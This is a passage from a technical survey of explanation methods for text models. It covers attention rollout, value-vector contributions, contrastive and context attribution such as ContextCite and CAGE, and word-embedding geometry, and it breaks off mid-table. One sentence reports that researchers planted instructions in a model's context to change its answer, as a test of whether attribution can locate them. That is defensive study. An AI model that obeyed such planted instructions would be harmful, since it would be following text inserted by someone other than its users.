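Rollout then multiplies the matrices of all the layers. Suppose the first position in layer 2 gives a weight of 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to the second position. In layer 1, the first position gives 0.8 to itself and 0.2 to the second, and the second position gives 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to itself. Averaging each matrix with the identity matrix changes the first position's weights to 0.6 and 0.4 in layer 2 and to 0.9 and 0.1 in layer 1. The second position's weights in layer 1 become 0.3 and 0.7. The second token's rollout score for the first position is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34, although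 the raw weight in layer 2 was 0.8.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". The correlation with leave-one-out scores was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout, but raw attention in the first layer, where little mixing has occurred, also reached 0.69. For a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, rollout raised the correlation with gradients only from 0.09 to 0.13. Attention flow, a variant that treats the weights as the capacities of pipes, had similar results but takes far more computation on long texts.

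Rollout still uses only attention weights, so it ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks. *AtMan* (2023) points out that it also disregards the model's output. This means it gives the same heatmap for "positive" and "negative". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden states change.

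### Adding the value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure the length of the vector each token adds to an attention head's output. The score is ‖αf(x)‖, where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the token's value vector after the head's output transformation.

Earlier studies of BERT had found that many heads attend strongly to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, even though changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors tend to be short where its weights are high, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the token contributes little. They concluded that a head can attend to the separator when it has nothing useful to collect. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but not consistently lower weights.

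The length of a vector doesn't show whether it supports the class, opposes it or points in a direction that the classifier head ignores. Other methods therefore include more of the network:

- Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, compute contributions between tokens from the whole attention block, including the residual connection and normalisation, and combine them across layers.
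- *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) also includes the feed-forward block. Its method, Value Zeroing, replaces one token's value vector with zeros and measures how much the layer's outputs change.
- Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, split each hidden state into one vector per input token and keep these parts separate through all the layers, up to the prediction.

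DecompX comes closest to the "contribution" column in the two-token table, because it converts each token's part into an effect on the prediction. Modarressi and colleagues report that it was consistently more faithful than gradient-based and earlier vector-based methods in standard tests. But attention weights are only one part of its calculation, and the method is more like relevance propagation than like reading an attention heatmap.

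### A theorem for one attention layer

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived what gradients and LIME measure in a simplified transformer. It has one attention layer with several heads, followed by a linear layer. With a single head, the class score is f = Σ αₜcₜ, where αₜ is the attention weight of token t and cₜ is what its value vector is worth to the class score, as in the two-token table. The gradient with respect to the token's embedding is then

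αₜ [ u + ((cₜ − f) / √d) k ],

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The vector u is the direction in which a change to the embedding raises cₜ most quickly, and k is the direction that attracts more attention to the token. The u term is the effect of changing the token's value, and the k term is the effect of changing its weight. In the two-token example, cₜ − f is 0.1 − 0.59 = −0.49 for the first token, so drawing more attention to it would lower the score.

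For a long text without repeated tokens, and with a large bandwidth, the LIME coefficient is approximately

1.5 × (αₜcₜ − αₕcₕ),

where αₕ and cₕ are the corresponding quantities for the unknown-word token that LIME puts in the token's place. Although the proof assumes distinct tokens, the formula also matched the output of the standard software well on reviews with repeated words.

Both formulas contain αₜ, which helps explain why attention often correlates with other methods. They also contain the value vectors and the final layer's weights, which attention scores omit and whose entries can be negative. If cₜ is zero, the token's own term in the LIME formula is also zero, however large its attention weight.

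The theorem proves that the three methods measure different things, but it doesn't establish that gradients or LIME are faithful. It applies only to a network without residual connections, feed-forward blocks or further layers. Lopardo and colleagues note that the link between gradients and attention may not hold in deeper models.

### Is there still a reason to use attention?

Bastings and Filippova argue that the dispute overlooked obvious alternatives to attention, namely gradients, relevance propagation and word removal. These methods were designed to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, which was the goal of most of the papers, usually for a model developer who needs a faithful answer. They follow the whole computation from the embeddings to the output, while an attention weight describes one step. Researchers even judged attention by its agreement with gradients,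 so it is unclear why they didn't use gradients instead.

Attention takes less computation than gradient methods because it needs no backward pass, but Bastings and Filippova consider this a weak argument, since a gradient takes only one backward pass and a line of code. They support research into what attention heads do, and they accept that attention can help other users. In one study, people finished a task faster with highlights from attention trained for the purpose.

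Later evidence mostly confirms that raw attention is unreliable. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that attention weights correlated weakly and inconsistently with Shapley interactions in a few sample sentences, while the gradients of the output with respect to those weights correlated better. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model that was told not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word received an average attention of 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when it complied, so the weights didn't distinguish failure from success.

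However, attention outperformed gradients in some removal tests from 2026, and a trained combination of heads can do better than a plain average. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network that uses 24 attention weights per token from BERT's last layer to predict which words people would mark as important. Its F1 scores against human annotations, which measure only plausibility, were 0.40 to 0.47 on three tasks it had not been trained on, compared with 0.35 to 0.40 for the best of 13 other methods on each task.

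*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that trains attention-based scores for faithfulness. AT2 gives each attention head one coefficient and scores a token by the weighted sum of its attention across all heads. It learns the coefficients by hiding random tokens from a language model and measuring how the probability of the model's response changes. On new texts, AT2 predicted the effects of removing tokens about as well as a surrogate model fitted separately to each text with many model runs. It also did better than the gradient norm, even on a model for which averaged attention did badly. The comparison favours AT2 somewhat, because the test removes tokens much as the training did.

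Once trained, AT2 took less than half the time of a forward pass and an eighth of the time of a backward pass. Training took the equivalent of about 64,000 forward passes, enough to fit a separate surrogate to each of 2,000 texts, with 32 passes per text. AT2 therefore saves computation only for explaining thousands of outputs from the same model.

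## Which parts of a prompt drive a generative model's answer?

A generative language model can classify a text without a classifier head. For example, a user can put a film review in the prompt and ask whether it is positive or negative. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a logit and a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If "positive" is more probable than "negative", the model has in effect classified the review as positive.

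With a classifier head, the obvious quantity to explain is the logit of the predicted class, but with a generative model the analyst has to choose one. The analyst can explain the logit or probability of a single token, such as "positive", or the difference between the logits of the two labels. If the model writes a longer answer, the analyst can explain the probability of the whole passage, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

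### Why one label and not the other

The choice matters even for a one-word answer. Suppose the prompt ends with the word "Answer", and removing words changes the logits as follows.

| Word removed | Logit of "positive" | Logit of "negative" | Score for "positive" alone | Score for the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | 7 | | |
| "Answer" | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| "enjoyable" | 8 | 8.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

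"Answer" gets the highest score for "positive" because it makes both labels more likely than other words, but it doesn't help the model choose between them, as "enjoyable" does. If only the two labels are possible, the probability of "positive" is the sigmoid of its logit minus the other label's logit, so this difference plays the same role as the logit of a two-class classifier.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) explains why a model predicted one token, the target, instead of another, the foil. It adapts the gradient norm, gradient times input and word removal by applying each method to the target's output minus the foil's. In the paper's example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Without a foil, gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last token before the prediction, here "from", which explains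 the "-ing" but not the choice of verb. In the contrastive explanations, "dog" supports "barking" over "crying", and "stop" supports it over "walking".

One test of the idea used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical choice, such as "themselves" or "herself" after "Many teenagers were helping". Contrastive scores generally picked out the word that determines the correct choice ("teenagers") better than ordinary scores did, especially when that word was far from the prediction. Ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. But the test assumes that the model relies on the grammatically relevant word, so it is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

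### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen argues that an attribution for a generative model has no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies the five parts of an Attribution Contract. Their initials spell SCOPE. The example in the table is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir".

| Part of the contract | What it specifies | One choice for explaining "noir" |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number to explain | The log-probability of "noir" |
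| Conditioning | What stays fixed | The generated words "Le chien est" |
| Output | The piece of output to explain | The token "noir" |
| Process | How the model generates text | Left to right, one token at a time |
| Eligible features | What can receive a score | The words of the prompt |

Fixed words stay in the model's input, but the attribution method doesn't vary them. Under the contract in the table, most of the attribution should go to "black". If the generated words are eligible too, much of it moves to "Le chien est", because these words also help to predict "noir". Both results can be correct. Methods that seem to be competing alternatives may differ in only one part of the contract. For example, the three Jacobian Scopes differ only in their score.

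Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model, using 120 factual questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. When every earlier token was eligible for attribution, the model's own generated words received 29% of it on average, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, mostly the start-of-text token, which is an attention sink.

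The question also influences the answer through the model's own words, because the model wrote them in response to the question. The 29% describes how the model predicted each next token from everything before it. Concluding from it that the question mattered less than the model's own words would be a mistake, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. In Nguyen's example, a developer investigates a false statement in a summary. The attribution falls mostly on the preceding words of the summary, so the developer decides that the source document was not to blame and looks for a fault in how the model generates text. To find out which part of the document led to the false statement, the developer should hold those preceding words fixed and make only the document eligible for attribution.

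Holding the generated words fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The new ranking correlated at 0.63 with the old one, and the two top-five lists had an average overlap of 0.56.

The choice of score had a similar effect. Nguyen explained the same token using its logit, log-probability and probability as the score, and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
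|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The log-probability depends on the logits of all the competing tokens, so a word can raise it by making competitors less likely. The last row is more surprising, because a probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together. At each point, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability. But Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path, so using the probability gives more weight to the points where the token is already likely.

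Nguyen also measured how far completeness fails in a mixture-of-experts model, where a component called the router assigns each token to particular sub-networks, or experts. The model's output can jump when the router switches a token to different experts along the path. When the router chose experts anew at every point, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the correct total was 56% with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen froze the selection made for the real input, the gap was 37% with 50 points and 17% with 200. However, the scores then leave out any influence a word has by changing which experts the model uses.

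A masked-diffusion model, which fills in masked positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, keeps its choices fixed by design. Its gap generally shrank as the number of points increased, reaching 13% with 2,048 points. The two models differ in many other ways, so this result is weaker evidence than the freezing experiment.

The rankings for OLMoE contained useful information despite the large gaps. They beat random orders for 91% of the generated tokens when Nguyen deleted the highest-scoring inputs first, and for 78% when Nguyen restored them first. The size of the gap correlated only weakly with these results (−0.26 and −0.22). A failure of completeness is therefore a poor reason to discard the rankings, though beating a random order is easy and doesn't show that they are good.

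### ContextCite: removing passages from the context

Many prompts contain documents, and the user wants to know which passages led to a statement in the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two versions of this question. Corroborative attribution looks for passages that support the statement, as a citation should, while contributive attribution looks for passages that caused the model to write it. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, there may be no supporting passage, but the misread sentence is still the cause.

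ContextCite is a contributive method and a close relative of LIME:

1. **Split the context.** The parts, called sources, are usually sentences.
2. **Remove sources at random.** Each source has an even chance of being left out. The experiments use as few as 32 of these shortened contexts.
3. **Score the original answer.** For each shortened context, the model computes the probability p of the answer it originally gave. It doesn't write a new one.
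4. **Transform the probability.** ContextCite converts p to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
5. **Fit a sparse surrogate.** Lasso fits a linear model with one coefficient per source, and the coefficients are the attribution.

Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives all the samples equal weight, so the surrogate mostly describes contexts with about half of the sources missing. ContextCite needs few samples because an answer usually depends on few sources. In theory, the number of samples required grows in proportion to the number of relevant sources, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 samples were enough to identify the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer. ContextCite can also use the same model runs to explain any individual statement in the answer, with the text before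 it held fixed.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues define two tests. The top-k log-probability drop is

log p(answer | full context) − log p(answer | context without the k highest-scoring sources).

If removing three sentences lowers the answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, its log-probability drops by log 10, or about 2.3. A larger drop means the method found sources that mattered more. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses new random removals of sources. For each removal, the analyst adds up the scores of the sources that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the answer, so it tests all the scores, not just the highest.

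ContextCite with 32 samples matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, the gradient norm and text similarity on three tasks: answering questions about Wikipedia articles, answering questions that need several documents, and summarizing news stories. Averaged attention came close for Llama-3-8B but did badly for Phi-3-mini. The LDS suits ContextCite particularly well because its surrogate is trained on the same kind of random removal, but a high score still shows that the surrogate can predict removals it hasn't seen. In another test, the researchers planted instructions in the context that changed the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

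ContextCite can also treat each word as a source. On a reading-comprehension dataset, it again matched or beat the other methods, but its LDS was lower than when the sources were sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because an answer depends on many words, or because words depend on each other more than sentences do and a linear surrogate can't represent those dependencies.

The ContextCite paper also describes cases where the method can fail even when it removes whole sentences. If several sources contain the same fact, removing one of them changes the answer little. Removing a sentence can also change what a later pronoun refers to. And if the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may get no source, because the model can still work out the age from the first, which stays in place when ContextCite removes the birth date from the context.

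### Following influence through the generated text

The missing source for "He is 34 years old" is the opposite error to the self-attribution fallacy. Holding the generated text fixed prevents a method from attributing the answer to that text, but also hides the prompt's influence through it. The problem grows when a model writes out a chain of reasoning before its answer. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address it with a method called CAGE.

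CAGE treats each generation step as a classification over the vocabulary, so any attribution method for classifiers can score the earlier tokens or sentences. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. These scores form a graph with arrows from earlier pieces of text to later ones. CAGE then multiplies the scores along each route from the prompt to the answer and adds the products.

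Suppose the statement about the birth year gets 0.9 of its score from a prompt sentence about the birth date and 0.1 from another prompt sentence. The statement about age gets 0.8 from the statement about the birth year and 0.1 from each prompt sentence. The birth-date sentence then has a total influence on the statement about age of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82, and the other sentence has 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. Without the indirect route, both would score 0.1. If A is the matrix of all the direct scores, the total influence is

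A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods. On mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences added, they measured the share of relevant sentences that received roughly equal portions of the attribution. CAGE raised this share in 17 of 20 combinations of model and method, for example from 0.26 to 0.44 for a removal method on Llama 3 8B. CAGE also did better than direct scores in all 80 comparisons in the main deletion tests, by an average of 16% on the mathematics problems and 11% on two other datasets. Walker and Ewetz did not compare CAGE with surrogate methods such as ContextCite.

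The rescaling has drawbacks. Setting negative scores to zero hides any sentence that counted against the answer, although Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made the results worse. And because the prompt sentences' scores always sum to 1, CAGE can't show that the prompt as a whole hardly mattered, for instance because the model answered from what it learned in training.

### TokenShapley: scores for single words

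A sentence of an answer can contain several facts from different places, so a user may want the source of one name or number. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores individual context tokens for each token of the answer. Exact Shapley values for the language model would take far too many model calls, so the method computes them for a simpler predictor. For each context token, this predictor stores the token and a vector for the text before it. To predict an answer token, it finds the stored vectors nearest to the vector for the text before that token, then takes a vote among the tokens stored with them. A context token's Shapley value is its average contribution to a correct vote, which an algorithm can compute exactly without running the language model again.

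On a dataset where people had marked the passage supporting each key phrase, TokenShapley found the right passage 92.5% of the time for Llama-3-8B, compared with 83.9% for a method based on hidden-state similarity. On another question-answering dataset, its F1 score was 0.417, barely above ContextCite's 0.412 with 256 samples.

These Shapley values describe the voting predictor, not the language model. A context token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the answer token, since any other token votes for the wrong answer. This works for quotations but not for classification, where the word "enjoyable" can't get credit if the model labels a review "positive". The weakness also shows in removal tests on questions that need several documents, where Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured an LDS of 0.12 for TokenShapley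 and 0.87 for ContextCite.

### How many model calls are enough?

Exact leave-one-out scores take one model call per token, which is impractical for a prompt of 100,000 tokens. In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues proved in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that, under one assumption, the number of calls needn't grow with the length of the prompt.

The method can remove a token gradually, by reducing the weight it receives in every attention layer from full strength to zero. The output, such as the log-probability of the answer, is then a smooth function of these weights, so a Taylor series around the full prompt can predict the effect of removing a token. One backward pass gives the first-order terms for all tokens. For the higher-order terms, the algorithm changes all weights at once in random directions, so each model call provides some information about every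 token. It removes the few tokens with the most uncertain estimates one at a time.

The assumption, called stability, is that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. This limits how many tokens can have large higher-order effects. The algorithm can then estimate all the leave-one-out scores to within an error proportional to ε, with a number of calls proportional to

√log(1/ε) / ε.

Halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of calls. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can reduce the number of calls by more than a constant factor.

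Each call computes several orders of derivatives, so it takes more computation than an ordinary run and requires access to the model's internals. The only experiment used a model with 1 billion parameters and a prompt of 12 passages, one of which contained the answer. The higher-order terms shrank over the four orders measured only after the researchers set the answer passage aside and computed its effect directly. They describe the test as a proof of concept and note that removing each of the 12 passages in turn might be faster. The estimates also have the usual limits of leave-one-out scores.

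Some commercial services return only text, without probabilities or gradients. For these services, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to recognise which prompts and responses belong together and a second to select the prompt sentences that best fit a given part of the response. In 64% to 75% of cases on conversational questions, the second network's top sentence was among those that other language models rated highest. This agreement measures plausibility, and a sentence can fit a response well without having caused it.

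### When the model already knows the answer

A language model can also draw on facts from its training, which researchers call in-weight knowledge. If a document in the prompt says that Paris is the capital of France, removing that document will hardly change the answer to a question about France's capital. As with "great" and "superb", the information is available twice, but here the second copy is in the model's weights, where the analyst can't delete it.

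Trinh and colleagues studied this problem in July 2026 by controlling what a model had learned. They used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six relevant passages in shuffled order. Three passages came from a collection of texts they then used to fine-tune the models (train them further), and three from a collection they withheld. They applied ContextCite, TokenShapley and two methods based on leave-one-out, AttriBoT and TracLLM, to three language models before and after fine-tuning.

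The rankings of the same passages changed considerably after training. Agreement between the rankings before and after was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale that gives most weight to the top positions and where 1 means identical. The researchers also tested whether the scores could be used to identify which passages the model had learned, using only questions that the model could answer without any context after training but not before. The best method reached 52%, while guessing would be right half the time.

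Trinh and colleagues call the attributions unfaithful because they think a passage that supports a correct answer should score highly even if the model has already learned its content. That is a stricter requirement than contributive attribution, which measures only whether the model needed the text. If the fine-tuned model no longer needs a passage, a lower score is correct. Still, the results show that a low score is ambiguous, because the passage may be irrelevant or may contain the exact fact that the model used from memory. A system that discards low-scoring passages could lose the best evidence for checking the answer.

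Neither of ContextCite's tests can detect the ambiguity. Both remove text from the prompt and measure the effect on the same model that produced the scores, so a method passes if it predicts that removing a fact the model already knows will change the answer little. ContextCite's linear datamodeling score (LDS) for LLaMA 3 8B was between 0.87 and 0.97 on the three main datasets, which did not control for what the model already knew.

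One precaution is to run the model once with no context. If the original answer is still likely, low scores for the passages are to be expected. But this run measures only how likely the whole answer is without context, so it can't show which passages the model had already learned. Trinh and colleagues included such a comparison when they adapted ContextCite and TracLLM to label the passages, and the labels were still no better than chance.

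## How are words, contexts and labels placed in one vector space?

TokenShapley looks up stored vectors near the current one, because texts with similar vectors tend to have similar next words. To explain classifiers, other methods score a word by how close its vector is to the vector of a label or of the whole text. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The meaning of a high cosine depends on how training placed the vectors.

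### word2vec: two vectors for every word

The word2vec software, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released in 2013, learns static embeddings from plain text. One version, continuous bag-of-words (CBOW), predicts a word from the words around it, and the other, skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle.

Both versions learn two vectors per word, which *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) calls the "input" (IN) and "output" (OUT) vectors. In CBOW, the IN vector represents a word as part of a context, and the OUT vector represents it as the target of a prediction. A target's score in a context is the dot product of its OUT vector and the average IN vector of the context words. The sigmoid turns this score into the probability that the target really occurred there. Training uses negative sampling, which raises this probability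 for the actual word and lowers it for k randomly drawn words.

This procedure determines what the dot product measures. Suppose the context is a single word c and the target is t. Real pairs of these words turn up at the rate p(t, c), and random pairs at the rate k × p(t)p(c). The best possible score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

t · c = log [ p(t, c) / (p(t)p(c)) ] − log k.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. In *context2vec*, Melamud, Goldberger and Dagan (2016) credit the proof to Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg. With k = 5, a pair that occurs together 20 times as often as chance should score 1.39, and one that occurs together exactly as often as chance should score −1.61, though real vectors only approximate these values.

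This formula would work poorly with a single vector per word. The dot product of a vector with itself is never negative, so the model would have to predict that every word is likely to appear near itself.

After training, the software keeps the IN vectors and discards the OUT vectors by default. Mitra, Nalisnick and colleagues (2016), in *A Dual Embedding Space Model for Document Ranking*, kept both. They trained CBOW on about 619 million search queries and compared word vectors within one set and across the two sets.

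| Vectors compared | Close to "yale" | Close to "eminem" |
|---|---|---|
| IN with IN | harvard, nyu, cornell | rihanna, ludacris, kanye |
| IN with OUT | faculty, alumni, orientation | rap, featuring, tracklist |

Training pulls a word's IN vector toward the OUT vectors of words that occur near it. "Yale" and "Harvard" have similar neighbours, so their IN vectors end up close even if the words rarely occur together. Comparing two IN vectors or two OUT vectors therefore finds words of the same type, while comparing an IN vector with an OUT vector finds words that share a topic. For sentiment, comparing vectors of the same kind can mislead, because "good" and "bad" fit into many of the same sentences.

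Zero is also not a natural neutral point for cosines between word vectors and context vectors. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that a skip-gram model's word vectors lie in a narrow cone and its context vectors point roughly the opposite way, so nearly all dot products between the two sets are negative. The vectors were more concentrated when the model was trained with more negative samples. GloVe, a similar method without negative sampling, didn't show the same pattern. An analyst can therefore compare these cosines with each other, but a negative value doesn't mean that two words are unrelated.

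### Context encoders: a vector for each use of a word

A word2vec vector for "bank" has to serve for both rivers and money. Horn (2017), in *Context encoders as a simple but powerful extension of word2vec*, starts from the fact that CBOW represents a position in a text by the IN vectors of the surrounding words. Context encoders build a word's embedding in the same way after training:

y = (a × global + (1 − a) × local)ᵀ W.

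W is the matrix of IN vectors, with one row per word. The global context vector records, for each vocabulary word, the share of the target word's occurrences in the training texts that have that vocabulary word nearby. The local context vector records the same for the current document, and the parameter a sets the balance between the two vectors.

Suppose "river" has the IN vector (1, 0) and "loan" has (0, 1). In the training texts, "bank" appears near "river" a quarter of the time and near "loan" the rest of the time. The table uses a = 0.6 for the two documents.

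| Where "bank" occurs | Embedding of "bank" | Cosine with "river" | Cosine with "loan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training texts only (a = 1) | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Document where it is always near "river" | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Document where it is always near "loan" | (0.15, 0.85) | 0.17 | 0.98 |

Horn tested the idea on named-entity recognition, the task of finding names and deciding whether each is a person, place or organisation. Context matters because "Chicago" is a place but "Chicago Bears" is a team. The F1 score rose from 30.59% with word2vec vectors to 39.92% with three changes. Using global contexts added 2.5 points, giving unseen words a vector from their local contexts added 1.7, and mixing local and global contexts for known words added 5.1. All these scores are low for the task because the classifier used only the embeddings and Horn trained word2vec on the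 task's small training set.

The embedding is a weighted sum of IN vectors, so a linear classifier's logit splits exactly into one contribution per context word, as in a bag-of-words model. The drawback is that word order has no effect.

### context2vec: a vector for the whole sentence around a word

context2vec, the method of Melamud and colleagues, replaces CBOW's average with a neural network that takes account of order. One LSTM reads the sentence from the left up to the missing word, and another reads from the right. A small network combines their outputs into one context vector. Training uses negative sampling again, so that each context vector ends up close to the vectors of words that fit the gap.

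The words closest to the context "This [ ] is due" included "item" and "offer". Those closest to "[ ] is due not just to mere luck, but to outstanding work and dedication" included "success" and "victory". The vectors also allow comparisons between two contexts or two target words. The context2vec model placed "gliding", "sailing" and "diving" near "flying", while skip-gram with a ten-word window placed "flew", "fly" and "aeroplane" near it. Melamud and colleagues report results near or above the best at the time on three tasks, including choosing the right word to fill a gap.

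A word close to a context isn't necessarily likely to appear there. PMI divides by a word's overall frequency, so a rare word that fits can score higher than a common one. When training drew random words in proportion to their frequency, the closest words to "John was [ ] last year" were "starstruck", "goal-less" and "unwed". When training oversampled rare words, the closest were "born", "late" and "married".

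Today's language models have a similar design, with the last hidden state as the context vector and the rows of the unembedding matrix as the target vectors. (Some researchers apply the same matrix to earlier layers to read those hidden states as words.)

### How much of a contextual embedding is static?

In a transformer, every token starts with a static embedding and ends with a contextual one. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much the two differ in BERT, GPT-2 (an early language model) and ELMo (an LSTM-based model). The study collected each word's vectors from at least five contexts and computed the share of their variance explained by the first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. It then subtracted the same share for randomly chosen words. The average adjusted share was below 5% in every layer of all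 three models.

The subtraction is necessary because contextual embeddings also occupy a narrow cone. In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine between two random words is close to 1. If that average is 0.99, two uses of "bank" with a cosine of 0.95 are less similar than an average pair of random words.

Ethayarajh concludes that one static vector would be a poor replacement for a word's contextual embeddings, and that the models producing these embeddings don't simply choose among a few fixed senses. The vectors for words such as "the" and "of" were among the most dependent on context, even though these words have few senses.

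However, the 5% figure may not show how large the static part of a word's vectors is. In GPT-2's layers 2 to 8, the average cosine between random words was about 0.6. If the vectors have similar lengths, a single direction must account for at least 60% of their squared length, but the reported share before the subtraction was only about 30%. The calculation most likely measured variation around the average vector, as "variance" normally implies. It would then leave out the average vector itself, which is the part that stays the same across contexts.

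Contextual embeddings contain enough static information to build good word vectors. Ethayarajh used the first principal component of a word's contextual embeddings as its static vector, then compared the similarities between these vectors with human ratings in SimLex-999, a standard test. The correlation was 0.315 for BERT's first layer, 0.233 for its last layer and 0.194 for GloVe. *One Word Is Not Enough* (Ranjan, 2025) describes a simpler method, by Bommasani and colleagues, that averages a word's embeddings over many sentences.

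Averaging a word's vectors can remove useful distinctions. Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, trained skip-gram with separate vectors for uses such as "run" the verb and "run" the noun. With 300 dimensions and a one-word window, this raised the correlation with human ratings of verb similarity from 0.341 to 0.370. When they averaged each word's vectors back together, the correlation fell to 0.337.

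The static embeddings at the input of a transformer also encode meaning. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted RoBERTa's 50,265 token embeddings into 200 clusters and judged by eye that 67 were clearly united by meaning. One cluster held positive words such as "fantastic" and "remarkable", and another negative words such as "horrible" and "disgusting". But a third mixed "sadness" and "anxiety" with "excitement", so neighbours in this space can have opposite sentiments. The clusters show what information is available to later layers, but they don't show whether a particular prediction uses it.

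### Labels as vectors

A classifier can place its labels in the same space as its words. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Embedding of Words and Labels for Text Classification*, built such a classifier, called LEAM. If a label has a descriptive name, such as "Business & Finance", its vector starts from the embeddings of those words. LEAM then classifies a text in four steps:

1. **Compare.** It computes the cosine between every word and every label.
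2. **Score.** A small trained layer combines the cosines of each word and its neighbours into one value per label, and LEAM keeps the highest.
3. **Average.** Softmax turns these values into weights that sum to 1, and the text's vector is the weighted average of the word embeddings.
4. **Predict.** A separate output layer turns the text's vector into one logit per label.

The classifier thus scores each word as part of its prediction. Wang and colleagues suggest that highlighting the high-scoring words in clinical notes could save doctors reading time.

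Like attention weights, these scores don't account for how each word's embedding affects the output layer's result. LEAM keeps only the highest value across the labels for each word, so "superb" and "dreadful" can both get large weights in the same review, whichever label the model predicts.

### Ranking words by closeness to the text

Cosine explanations can also be added to an existing classifier. In *Improving the Explainability of Neural Sentiment Classifiers via Data Augmentation*, Chen and Ji (2019) encoded each word of a review separately with the classifier's text encoder, then ranked the words by the cosine between each word's vector and the vector of the full review.

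They compared this method with LIME using a coherence score. An explanation usually counts as coherent if its top words have the same sentiment as the prediction, according to a sentiment dictionary. If the words have no sentiment, it counts as coherent when the prediction is wrong. LIME scored higher for both classifiers on all three sets of film reviews. On full-length reviews, the difference was small for a recurrent network (0.78 for LIME and 0.74 for cosine) but large for a convolutional one (0.76 and 0.23), even though the convolutional network was 90% accurate.

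Coherence measures plausibility, so these numbers don't establish which method is more faithful. But a basic limitation of the cosine method is that it doesn't use the output layer, so it compares all the coordinates of the text's vector, including any that the output layer ignores. Chen and Ji also trained the convolutional network with an extra class of reviews whose sentiment words had been removed. The cosine method's coherence rose to 0.53, and accuracy stayed at 90%.

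Text encoders can represent single words poorly. Ranjan tested seven recent encoders, trained mainly or probably on sentences, and found that one of them, voyage-3, gave similarities between single words that had almost no correlation with human ratings (−0.07 on SimLex-999). Putting "Represent the semantic concept:" before each word raised the correlation to 0.59. A low cosine may therefore occur because a single word is an unusual input for the encoder, rather than because the word is unimportant.

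### Why closeness is not contribution

A word's closeness to the predicted label, or to the text's vector, shows an association but doesn't show that the word helped cause the prediction. For example, one small classifier adds up the vectors of a review's words and uses the second coordinate of the sum as the logit for "positive". The label "positive" has the vector (2, 1). Positive reviews in the training data often mentioned Oscars, so "Oscar" lies close to the label. The review contains "Oscar" and "superb", and its other words have zero vectors.

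| Word | Vector | Cosine with the label | Cosine with the text | Change in logit if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Oscar" | (4, 0) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
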